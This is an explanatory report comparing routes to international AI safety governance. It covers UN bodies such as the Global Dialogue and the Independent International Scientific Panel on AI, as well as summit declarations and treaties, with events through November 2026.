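# Governing AI safety through the United Nations, compared with summits and treaties

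## What are the three routes to international rules on AI safety?

AI safety governance is the set of rules and institutions meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents and the loss of human control. Most of these rules are national. Governments that want common rules have three main routes. They can work through the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states. They can endorse a summit declaration, a political statement without legal force. Or they can conclude a treaty, a written agreement that legally binds the states that consent to it.

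The routes overlap because the UN is a place to negotiate, and a treaty is a legal agreement that those negotiations can produce. States have negotiated many treaties there, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989. A government that favours governing AI "through the UN" may therefore mean anything from a yearly discussion to a binding convention.

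### Why a national rule may not be enough

A government can regulate companies on its own territory, but AI models, the chips that run them and the harm they do all cross borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers a computer needs to run it), anyone with suitable hardware can copy them, and the developer's government cannot recall those copies by passing a law later. Chinese developers publish many of their models this way, and by September 2026 American companies were using them, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). US-led export restrictions keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, so US decisions affect what Chinese developers can build. An attacker in one country can also use a model to attack a bank or a hospital in another.

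The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which favours a UN-centred system, concludes that countries acting alone struggle to constrain AI and cannot escape its effects. Its reasoning is stronger than its statistics. The paper cites 11,079 incidents counted by the European Union's cybersecurity agency between July 2023 and June 2024. Only 322 of these, about 3%, affected several EU members at once. Many of the others may have come from abroad, but the count includes all cyber incidents, not just those involving AI. The paper also cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. That figure comes from a database of news reports, so heavier press coverage alone would increase it.

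Competition is the other difficulty. Safety rules slow developers down and cost them money. If one state imposes them and its rival does not, the cautious state's developers bear these losses while the state still faces the risk from the rival's systems. Both states might prefer that both be careful, yet each might refuse to go first. ABC News reported that US President Donald Trump has made a similar argument, saying that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States and that the nation that leads in AI "wins". In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also addressed this rivalry but called for a slowdown. He wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also urged the United States to keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt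 global governance.

National law still matters a great deal because the UN has no inspectors inside AI companies and no court that can fine them, so international rules take effect largely through governments that apply them at home. The most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, known as frontier AI, come mainly from the United States and China, and strict laws in those two countries would cover most of them. Much of the case for international rules is that they could give those two governments a reason to regulate. Another worry is about the rest of the world. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, counted more than eighty countries working on AI strategies or laws with differing philosophies. He warned that companies deploying AI across these countries could escape clear accountability.

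### Who decides what at the United Nations

The United Nations Charter of 1945 divides the organisation's powers among several organs. In the General Assembly, every member state has one vote. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, but it can only make recommendations to states on these matters. Its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The resolution added no new legal duty, though a state that ignored the call might breach human rights treaties it had already joined.

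The Assembly has real power over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and creates subsidiary bodies, but it cannot order a government to test an AI model. In August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting open to all member states, which the United Nations describes on its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

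In the General Assembly, budget decisions and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Most other questions need a simple majority. In practice, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, without a vote because no state formally objects. Six Main Committees prepare the drafts, with the First Committee handling disarmament and the Second handling economic questions.

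In November 2026, for example, the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42. The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The United States and the European Union had objected to it, and the United Kingdom said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. That lack of consensus matters because Assembly texts of this kind are only recommendations, and 57 governments have already voted against this one.

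The Security Council has far stronger powers. It has 15 members, and under Article 25 of the Charter all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Before using its coercive powers, it must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order states to cut economic relations or communications with an offender, and may use force if it considers those measures inadequate. Nothing in the Charter excludes AI from these powers. An order about dangerous AI would have a rough precedent in resolution 1540, which in 2004 obliged every state to adopt laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

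The veto makes such an order unlikely. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favor and none against from the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains. China and the United States, the two leading countries in frontier AI, can each stop any binding measure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* reports that by August 2026 Russia, including the Soviet Union before it, had blocked 162 resolutions and the United States had cast 95 vetoes.

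Debate is easier. On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate its risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres heads the Secretariat, the UN's staff, which organises meetings, writes reports and keeps treaty texts. He cannot impose a rule on any state, but he can gather advisers, as he did with the 39 experts who published *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024.

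Specialised agencies are linked to the UN under its Charter, but each has its own founding agreement and membership. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) develops technical standards for communications and holds a regular summit called AI for Good. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It also offers governments one method for assessing how ready they are for AI and another for assessing a system's ethical impact. Texts like the UNESCO recommendation are soft law, meaning principles, standards and commitments that guide conduct but are not legally binding.

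### How states make a summit declaration

A government can hold a summit without a charter. It offers to host, chooses whom to invite and circulates a draft. Officials from the invited states negotiate the wording before the leaders or ministers arrive, and at the end the host publishes the text with the names of the governments that endorse it. Any government can decline to endorse the text, and those that do endorse it normally don't need a vote in parliament. The host can also collect pledges from companies, which cannot become parties to an ordinary treaty between states.

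A text's legal status depends on whether the states intended to create legal duties, not on its title. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to create such duties. But the 1984 Joint Declaration by the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force in 1948, later gained some through custom, the general practice that states come to accept as law. The declarations from the AI summits are political statements, and no state has to ratify them.

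Governments held four such summits between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Oweke judges that the summits drew attention and resources but struggled to turn high-level promises into coordinated, lasting results.

### How a treaty comes into force

A treaty begins when the General Assembly, a regional organisation or a group of governments decides to negotiate one. The negotiators then adopt a text, which fixes the wording but doesn't bind anyone. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty by resolution. A conference called for the purpose needs a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

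States then sign the treaty. A signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but for most large treaties it consents to be bound only when it ratifies. Before ratifying, a government must obtain any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

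Entry into force is the last step, and the treaty normally sets the condition for it. Most multilateral treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require particular kinds of state to be among them. If an AI treaty took effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, neither would have to fear being bound without the other, but either could prevent it from taking effect. A state may also attach a reservation, which exempts it from certain provisions, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

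These procedures can take a long time. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies them, in 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. States can save time by starting with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and a procedure and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, called protocols. They concluded one on the ozone layer in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, which set specific obligations on the substances that destroy ozone.

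### What an international arrangement can do

Most writers on international AI institutions have based their proposals on existing bodies. A 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, summarised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), lists seven models, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. A frequent example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an AI counterpart with three tasks: developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting frontier AI, and sharing access and benefits. A finer breakdown lists eight functions.

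| Function | What it involves | What it demands of states |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Governments exchange views and learn where they differ | A venue and a willingness to attend |
| Scientific assessment | Experts review the evidence on capabilities and risks | Independent experts with access to good data |
| Norm-setting | States agree on what counts as responsible conduct | Agreement on a text |
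| Technical standards | Specialists specify how to test or secure a system | Regulators or companies that adopt the standard |
| Incident notification | A state warns others of an accident or attack | Named contacts and a threshold for reporting |
| Verification | Inspectors or other parties check whether a party is doing what it promised | Access to data centres, records or chips |
| Enforcement | States impose a cost on a violator | Legal authority and the will to use it |
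| Help for poorer states | Richer states supply training, computing power or money | Funds |

A resolution or a summit is enough for discussion, scientific assessment and norm-setting. Incident notification can start with two governments. In September 2026, for example, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Verification requires much more of states, which have to let outsiders inspect facilities that hold commercial and military secrets.

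Arms control usually pairs a legal duty with an inspection agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states promise not to spread nuclear weapons, and the IAEA, which checks that they keep the promise. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where the veto applies again, but it does not punish states itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that most analyses stress the limits of the IAEA as a model, including its past difficulties with enforcement. It raises the possibility that AI will end up with several overlapping institutions instead of one agency.

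### Five tests for comparing the routes

Which states need to take part depends on what a rule covers, so the number of participants can mislead. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, but a rule on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, however many others joined. A rule on how hospitals or police forces use AI would need much wider membership.

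The depth of an agreement is how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. Depth is harder to measure than compliance but more important, because governments that promise only what they already planned to do will all comply without changing anything.

Speed is how quickly states can bring a rule into effect and revise it. A technical threshold written into a treaty can be out of date before the last state ratifies it. Verifiability is whether other parties could detect a broken promise. They have some chance of checking a limit on the size of data centres, but almost none of checking a promise to develop AI "responsibly". Durability is whether an arrangement survives a change of government or a dispute between its members. A party leaving a treaty must usually give formal notice and wait, but a government can stop honouring a declaration without telling anyone.

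An arrangement rarely does well on all five. A small-group agreement, among a few states chosen for their power or shared outlook, may be quick and deep but leaves out most of the world. In a body of 193 members that works by consensus, any government can hold out for weaker wording.

### Chronology, November 2023 to November 2026

- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit endorse a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
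- March 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI.
- May 2024: At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union commit to a network of AI safety institutes.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens a framework convention on AI for signature, and UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations pages identify as the origin of the Scientific Panel.
- August 2025: The General Assembly establishes the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
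- February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members, and India hosts the fourth AI summit.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- September 2026: China and the United States agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.
- November 2026: The Assembly's Second Committee approves Russia's draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57.

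## What has the UN set up, and what did its first Global Dialogue produce?

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue began as proposals from experts. In October 2023 Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society but spoke only for themselves. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Three days later the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that forms part of the Pact for the Future. The Compact's negotiators could already read the experts' interim report, published in December 2023, and a draft of the final report had leaked by August 2024.

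The Compact is soft law, and one of its five objectives concerns AI. Under that objective, states committed to study where the technology is heading, make their rules compatible, help developing countries use and govern AI, and promote transparency and human oversight. They also promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but left the terms of both to later negotiations.

### What the experts asked for and what states accepted

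The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. States accepted the panel and the dialogue with few changes, and the other five have had mixed fortunes.

| What the Advisory Body recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel that reports every year | The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | The Assembly created the Global Dialogue, which meets once a year |
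| An exchange to register AI standards and find gaps in them | Standards bodies run a shared database, and the Compact urges them to cooperate |
| A network of centres that train officials and researchers | Guterres announced a network in July 2026, after more than 20 states had nominated centres |
| A global fund to give poorer countries computing power, data and skills | In July 2026 Guterres was still preparing his recommendations to the Assembly |
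| A global framework for the data used to train AI | A UN working group discusses the governance of data in general |
| An AI office in the Secretariat | The Secretariat has an office for all digital and emerging technologies |

The fund is the largest gap. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, according to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening session. He called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.

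The Advisory Body's experts never included inspection in the plan, so states did not remove it. The experts considered an international AI agency but chose not to recommend one for the time being. They wrote that states might need a stronger institution, able to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Neither the experts nor the Compact specified when the risks would be serious enough.

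Some commentators thought even the seven recommendations went too far. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, responded to the leaked draft by pointing out that governments had already built networks on AI policy and safety outside the UN. He wanted the UN to focus on access to AI and capacity-building instead of adding a structure on top of those networks. States ended up fairly close to his view. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue describes it as a complement to existing efforts, including those of the G7, G20 and OECD.

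### The terms of resolution 79/325

States took eleven months to settle the terms, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN's account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows that the main blocs wanted different things. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities, above all capacity-building and a real part in AI decisions. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of groups other than governments.

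The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI text but chose not to. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it.

The resolution gives the Dialogue seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
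- the compatibility of different countries' rules
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue does not cover military AI. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that it "is about civilian AI", but that AI "does not respect that line" because armed forces use the same models and chips. This is a serious limit for AI safety governance. A model that can find flaws in software can help both a bank's security team and a military hacking unit, and the Dialogue can discuss only the first use. Guterres also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that select and kill people without human control, but states are discussing such a ban elsewhere.

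Each year the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-chairs. For 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The ITU, UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and Guterres's executive office provide their staff jointly, rather than a single AI office doing so, with the ITU and UNESCO coordinating the Geneva meeting.

Voluntary contributions help people from developing countries attend, and the resolution requires the UN to publish these contributions. The UN lists four contributors for 2026: the ASEAN Foundation in Southeast Asia, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. That is a narrow funding base for a meeting presented mainly as one where every country has a seat.

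The most important term is the one on outcomes, under which the United Nations states that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" and that each one ends with a summary by the co-chairs. The UN argues that countries can take part on an equal footing when they do not have to bargain over a text. Another benefit is that no delegation can strike out a sentence, because delegations do not have to approve the summary. But for the same reason, the summary does not commit any government to anything, and a government can ignore passages it dislikes.

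### Two days in Geneva

The President of the General Assembly formally launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Eight months of consultations preceded the first full meeting, and organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, are among the Dialogue's more thorough critics.

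The organisers grouped the seven themes into four sessions. One dealt with AI's opportunities and implications, and another with human rights, transparency and oversight. A third covered the gap between countries with and without AI capacity, along with open-source software and open models. The fourth combined safe, secure and trustworthy AI with the "interoperability" of governance approaches, according to the UN's main page for the Dialogue. This means that different national rules can work together, for example by accepting the same test results. Participants therefore discussed safety in the same session as a subject that is mostly about regulatory paperwork, and this affected what they said.

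The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the ITU's AI for Good summit. The UN counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. Other counts differ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, and the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100. Aneja and Gupta note that the United States took little or no part.

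In his opening speech, Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities. Under safety, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wanted governments to resolve that systems with global reach must meet standards "worthy of global trust". He did not say which systems would count as frontier, what the baselines would require or who would do the testing. When he took the idea to the Security Council in November, he added independent oversight, which partly answers the question of who would do the testing.

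His proposal on children was far more concrete. He asked companies to accept an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies should not release a system that children can use unless it has child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. They should not let their AI generate sexual images of children, and they must detect, report and remove such images. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to human help. The pledge is voluntary, but a regulator could check whether a company follows these rules, which nobody could yet do for the frontier baselines.

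Guterres also urged AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. An online Partnerships Hub for the meeting displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments and other groups.

The UN proposes to bring coherence to the world's AI governance, but its own agencies run most of their AI capacity-building work separately. The agencies presented a catalogue of their AI projects, and a UNESCO official said that 66 UN entities were running 623 capacity-building initiatives, of which only 87 (about 14%) involved more than one entity, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

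### The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI

The safety session lasted almost three hours on the second morning. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization opened it by noting that countries use different sockets and voltages, yet travellers can charge their laptops because engineers have built adapters. She compared this to AI laws, saying that harmonising them was neither realistic nor entirely necessary, but that interoperability was essential. The United Nations' transcript of the session, *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that the speakers who followed mostly discussed AI safety in those terms.

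Costa Rica's co-chair, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that the world has enough AI principles and needs a common way to prove that people are applying them. She began by noting that in 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and those in China 35, against 13 from everywhere else. The United States also held roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. She said the countries that own the computers have more say over which risks to measure, which tests count and which languages to test in. Models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, so a test in English may miss the problem.

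She proposed "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, countries would make progress on shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, incident reports that other countries can use, and methods for evaluating models in many languages. They would also start working towards mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests, audits and certificates. Each country could introduce these at its own pace and keep its own laws.

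Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that without such links, developers can move to places with weak oversight and small firms struggle to follow many sets of rules. Poorer states, he said, may have to copy a dominant country's framework or lose access to trade and investment. As one remedy, he suggested connecting regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing a product under a regulator's supervision before wide release) so that countries could run trials together and share the evidence.

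Two speakers described their attempts to connect existing frameworks. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's government, said officials had compared the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, with a framework from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. They found some gaps but many more points in common.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to comply with many countries' rules, was less encouraging. His team had tried to build an AI model that would match one set of rules to another, but it did not work well, partly because the rules use words such as "transparency" differently. In a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, he said, the word means that a model's output must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means that a company must keep logs and supply evidence. He concluded that a shared vocabulary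 would not be enough and that someone would have to compare the rules control by control, several levels down.

His experience is a warning for the Costa Rican plan, which starts with shared terms. Iida's finding does not contradict that experience, because two voluntary frameworks can agree on broad aims and use similar words while their detailed duties differ. The plan is still worth pursuing, and incident reports that other countries can read would be useful even if it achieved nothing else. But interoperability is no substitute for Guterres's baselines, which set a minimum that every system must meet. Interoperable rules let two regulators trust each other's evidence, but both may still require too little.

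Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-chaired the session with Costa Rica, came closest to joining the two. She recalled Guterres's call for frontier baselines and recommended three steps for the next year. The first was to connect the Scientific Panel with other safety reports and with the international network of AI safety institutes. The second was to get more disclosure from companies, and independent evaluators able to interpret it. The third was for the Dialogue to define a shared baseline of good practice and measure progress against it at each yearly meeting. For the most severe risks, she said, governments should take precautionary action on the advice of independent experts.

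A yearly measurement of that kind would give the Dialogue a task that doesn't require a treaty. Governments and companies would have to supply the information, and none of them has promised to. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, published in Fortune two months later, Finlay (2026) wrote that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists.

### What the co-chairs concluded

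López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They found four areas of "emerging convergence", whose wording the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development and innovation and has wide-ranging implications, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
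- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to cooperate.

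None of the four areas mentions frontier AI, loss of human control, or the use of AI to build weapons or attack computer networks. The word "safety" does not appear in them. Risk comes up once, as something to weigh against opportunity, and harm comes up once, in connection with children. The first three areas correspond closely to the sessions on opportunities, divides and human rights. The fourth is the nearest match to the safety session, but takes from it only the call for "interoperable approaches". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a short account by the civil society project CADE, lists similar recurring themes for the whole document, including divides, capacity, rights, children and cooperation.

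The subject had come up before the meeting. The UN's own news service previewed the Dialogue with *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026), a story about whether AI could benefit everyone without causing such harm. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), from a research centre at New York University, had proposed that the Dialogue deliver a roadmap with a common framework for testing frontier models as its first annex, but the Geneva meeting produced no such framework.

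Civil society groups had also asked for the summary to cover severe risks. On 31 July, five coalitions jointly asked in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) for the summary to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also wanted it to list cases that warrant a ban or moratorium, including AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, mass biometric surveillance, and social scoring. The four areas of convergence included neither request.

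The co-chairs probably recorded agreement where they found it. Every government can support protecting children and closing divides, and neither aim obliges the United States or China to slow down a developer. On harder matters, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the summary as saying that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The co-chairs had also needed careful diplomacy to keep the support of every member state, even in designing the four sessions. The summary's near-silence on frontier AI is therefore weak evidence about how worried governments are, and better evidence of how little they could all agree to say in the summer of 2026.

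The balance that the co-chairs struck is defensible. Most countries at the meeting do not build frontier models, and their immediate problem is dependence on those who do. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes their choice as between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, with consequences for safety in either case. A government without engineers who can test a model has to rely on the supplier's claims about it. Capacity-building can therefore improve safety by protecting the users of dangerous systems, though it does not make the systems themselves less dangerous.

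### Whether discussion can lead to rules

The main criticism of the Dialogue comes from Aneja and Gupta, who write that the UN can bring people together but has no authority to turn what they say into enforceable commitments or to hold powerful actors to account. They add that researchers and affected communities had already documented, before the Geneva meeting, many of the harms discussed there. Another forum adds little for those harms, because the missing step is action. Aneja and Gupta also object that the discussions rarely identified those responsible, whether frontier AI companies or the governments that promote and misuse the technology.

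They propose separating the issues that still need debate from the harms that are already well documented. The Dialogue would state clear expectations for the documented harms, including mandatory disclosure and red lines, and would help regulators with practical tools such as purchasing standards and incident reports. The tools are the most realistic part, because a regulator can copy a template purchasing rule without anyone's permission, while mandatory disclosure needs a law in the countries where the companies are based.

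Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the enforcement problem before the Dialogue met, and noted that UN processes on cybersecurity and internet governance share it. It also warned that such institutions may not keep pace with the technology, and doubted that they could raise the alarm about an approaching catastrophe and broker the cooperation to prevent it. The Dialogue meets for only two days a year, which makes it unsuitable for handling an emergency.

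PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN is present where people feel the effects of frontier AI but absent where companies produce it. It proposes a small permanent evaluation unit, which the UN could assemble from existing bodies such as its International Computing Centre. AI companies would be invited to extend to the unit the voluntary testing agreements they already honour in London and Washington. This would be cheap and need no treaty, but it would depend entirely on the consent of the companies, which might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an organisation that answers to 193 governments.

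Defenders of the Dialogue reply that rules need legitimacy before they can have force. Oweke, addressing sceptics of a UN role, argues that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value it for this legitimacy, because the UN is the only platform where every country can help shape global rules. He gives taxation as an example. Developing countries considered the OECD's division of taxing rights unfair and objected to who had a say in it. They took the matter to the UN, which led to the current negotiations on a framework convention on tax cooperation.

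The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) accepts much of this but warns that the inclusiveness that gives the process its legitimacy also pushes the result towards the minimum that all participants will accept.

Countries can agree on rules before any universal discussion. The G7 countries drew up the Hiroshima code, and the Council of Europe opened its convention for signature, before the Dialogue existed. The case for holding a universal discussion first is stronger when a rule is meant to apply in every country, for instance to stop developers from moving to wherever oversight is weakest, because governments that had no part in writing it have less reason to enforce it. The tax example supports this, but it also shows that states eventually have to move from discussion to a negotiation with a mandate to produce a text, a mandate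 the Dialogue does not have.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and the development goals. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. The United Nations says the Scientific Panel's next annual report will inform the discussions.

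Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation dates to September 2027. Governments will still not negotiate at the Dialogue itself, but they will have to agree on something for the first time since they adopted the resolution. Williams and Cha have less than seven months between their appointment and the meeting, and the divided committee vote of November 2026 suggests that agreement will be hard to reach.

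The value of the common understandings will depend largely on which areas they cover. If they repeat the four convergences of 2026, governments could accept them without changing any policy. A shared format for incident reports or a list of risks that every frontier developer should test for would also be modest, but either would give Guterres's baselines some content. Costa Rica's proposal already has the 2027 meeting as its deadline, and officials could do most of that work without a new institution.

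Participants have also asked for changes to the process. At a meeting with the co-chairs directly after the Geneva Dialogue, people from civil society, universities and companies wanted to know more about how the organisers shape the agenda and use submissions, according to the Global Network Initiative. The five civil society coalitions asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and more direct exchange between governments and everyone else. They also want stronger links between the Dialogue and the separate series of AI summits, the next of which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.

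## What can a UN scientific panel add?

Governments need a shared account of what AI systems can do and how well the safeguards work before they can agree on common understandings in 2027. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel to write that account.

### Who sits on the Panel and what they may do

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot join. More than 2,600 people applied. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 whom Guterres recommended. The United States voted against and complained about the "nontransparent way"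 in which the UN had chosen them. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

The panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning. Ressa is a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

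Candidates had to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep declaring them. The resolution requires the UN to make donations public, but not these declarations. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out that practice elsewhere varies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps its experts' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

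Some members work for companies that the Panel assesses. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding everyone with industry ties would deprive the Panel of people who know how companies build frontier systems. Publishing the individual declarations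 would have a much smaller downside and would help readers judge such allegations.

The panel has a narrow mandate to analyse existing research, excluding military AI, and write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can tell governments that developers set their own risk thresholds, but they can't tell governments to set them instead. It is hard to inform policy without recommending it. In its Preliminary Report, for example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, states and scientists.

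### The Preliminary Report of July 2026

The panel's members had about three months to write their first report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They released the report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. It covers seven domains, from agriculture to child safety. Its main message on safety is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

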